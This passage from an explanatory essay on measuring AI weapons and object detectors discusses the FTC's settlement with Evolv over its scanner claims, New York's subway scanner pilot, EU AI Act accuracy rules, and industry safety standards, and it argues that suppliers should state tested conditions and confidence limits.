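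The second charge concerned the evidence. Evolv had promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, had worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and had sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago reports that the public version, on a 2021 field test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, ran to 25 pages. A 52-page version became public only after someone released it by mistake in response to a records request. In that version, the scanner detected most guns but only 58% of knives. A buyer who had asked for the raw results, or for the detection rate for each kind of weapon, would have known not to rely on the scanner for knives.

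A court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making misleading claims about weapons detection, harmless items, false alarms, test results or any other important aspect of performance. Evolv must have "competent and reliable evidence" whenever it makes such a claim. The order defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that professionals in the field generally accept as accurate. Evolv must also keep customer complaints and a copy of every advertisement, so a future investigator would have both the claims and some of the field records.

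Evolv paid no fine, but it had to let certain schools cancel their contracts within 60 days. Schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023 qualified unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more scanners after using the first ones for over 45 days.

The order applies only to claims Evolv chooses to make. It does not require the company to publish a detection rate or list the objects its scanners can tell apart, so Evolv could comply by advertising less.

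Evolv disputes the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. No court ruled on the allegations. Evolv (2024) said the inquiry concerned past marketing language and the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The right to cancel covered 237 scanners, about 4% of those in use. When the 60 days ended, Evolv (2025) announced that 60 of the 65 eligible customers had kept their contracts and four had added scanners.

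The company is right that the FTC did not try to take the scanner off the market. But the complaint alleged that the scanner failed to detect weapons reliably, which is a criticism of the product as well as the advertising. The schools' decisions are good evidence that most of them were satisfied. They are weak evidence about how well the scanner detects weapons, because staff see every false alarm but usually don't learn about a knife that it missed.

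New York's police tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the results that the police released:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 |
| False alerts | 118 |
| Knives | 12 |
| Guns | 0 |

The police reported a false-alert rate of 4.29% of all scans. If each knife caused one alert, there were 130 alerts and 91% of them were false. Both percentages are correct, and a press officer could choose either. The 50% in the school case is also ambiguous, because neither Ferguson's statement nor the FTC's announcement defines it. At a school of 1,000, there would be 500 searches each morning if half of all students set off the alarm, but there might be very few if half of all alarms were false.

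The pilot can't show how well the scanners detect guns, because the people who walked through may not have had any, or the scanners may have missed some. The police also declined to say whether the 12 knives were illegal or ordinary pocket knives that passengers are allowed to carry. If most were pocket knives, the scanners found almost nothing the police were looking for.

The pilot does provide a rough estimate of the workload. At the same rate, a million passengers would cause about 43,000 false alerts. ABC News notes that the police did not say how long each screening took or how many officers it needed, so nobody outside the department can work out the cost from that figure.

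### What the rules require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers will have to state the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for certain police uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

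Article 15 doesn't apply to some products. Under Article 2(2) (reproduced in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in the products listed in Section B of Annex I. These include cars and aircraft, so Article 15 won't require a carmaker to declare how far away its software can recognise a pedestrian. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

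Where Article 15 does apply, it leaves the choice of metric to the supplier. It doesn't mention range, false alarms per hour, confidence limits or which objects a system must tell apart. A supplier could therefore declare only accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. If one candidate in 10,000 is a person, software that never reports a person is 99.99% accurate.

Technical standards could close this gap. The Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it follows the official European standard for it. By October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The others were still in development. A standard for accuracy could require suppliers of detection systems to state the task level and the alternatives. This would help buyers more than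 any minimum percentage.

The main automotive standards require evidence but let developers decide what to measure. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger such failures, set their own targets for acceptable risk, and test against those targets. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI, including the data used to train and test it. Neither document specifies a recognition range or which objects a car must distinguish.

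UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, comes closer. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Part of that argument is that the system's list of object types covers the objects it will encounter, and that the system classifies them well enough. An assessor who follows UL 4600 would ask why a car's software has no separate label for a child. But the developer still writes the list and argues for what counts as "well enough", so one conforming product can tell children from adults while another can't.

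The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version also calls for rigorous testing in realistic conditions and senior approval for some weapons. It gives no minimum probability of correct identification, and it doesn't specify whether a weapon must recognise a tank, identify it as a T-72, or establish whose it is, which may be impossible from the picture alone.

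Leaving the level open is defensible, since a floodlight, a car and a missile each need a different one. But a rule can still require suppliers to state the level they tested and the alternatives they tested against, and none of these documents clearly does so.

### Cost, secrecy and false precision

Suppliers can fairly complain about cost. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes data collection as often the main expense in developing a target recogniser, since it can involve aircraft, a rented test range and foreign military vehicles with paid drivers. Tests that use people as targets may need ethics board approval, which can take up to a year, and sometimes each site needs approval from a separate board.

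The field test cost much less. At three minutes a pass, 120 people take six hours, and the 40 hours of recording need hardly any staff. Costs rise quickly when a supplier wants to claim more. Supporting 99% detection in each of eight combinations of light, clothing and weather would take at least 2,392 passes, all successful. A small company probably can't afford that, but it can test one combination and claim only that one. Several school districts could also share the cost of testing a product they all plan to buy.

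Each new software version needs a new test, which adds to the cost. Rerunning the old video is an inexpensive way to catch a version that has become worse, but it can't replace new trials as evidence that a version has improved.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing the limits of weapons detectors than those of most products. A published list of the knives that a scanner misses would help someone choose one that it wouldn't detect. Suppliers also want to protect their software from competitors, and armies don't want an enemy to know the range at which a sensor fails.

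An auditor can carry out most of the steps using only the software's boxes, labels and scores. The supplier can run the software on the auditor's new recordings while the auditor watches, so the auditor doesn't need the code or the network's internal settings. The supplier can then publish the overall rates and conditions, and show the list of missed knives only to buyers who agree to keep it confidential. This arrangement protects the public only if the auditor is independent. The allegations about Evolv's stadium report show why a buyer should ask who designed the test, who paid for it and who edited the results.

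Some secrecy also helps the audit, since the supplier shouldn't see the confusers until the day of the test.

The last objection is that a figure such as "at least 90% with 95% confidence" looks more certain than it is. *Definitions and Performance Measures* criticizes confidence bounds in general on this point, because they usually lack a rigorous statistical model and because they apply to a carefully designed closed experiment, not to "the infinitely varying real world". The limits in the example cover only chance variation in which 120 people walked past and when the false alarms occurred. They don't allow for long grass, a dirty lens or a person in a wheelchair.

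Each of the three limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all three are right could be as low as 85%. A supplier who wants 95% confidence in the whole claim has to use wider limits or run a longer test.

These are good reasons to round the figures and print the conditions beside them. Leaving out the limits would make the problem worse, because "95% detection" looks just as precise and the buyer can't tell whether the system detected 114 people out of 120 or 19 out of 20. A result of 19 out of 20 would support a detection rate of only 78%.
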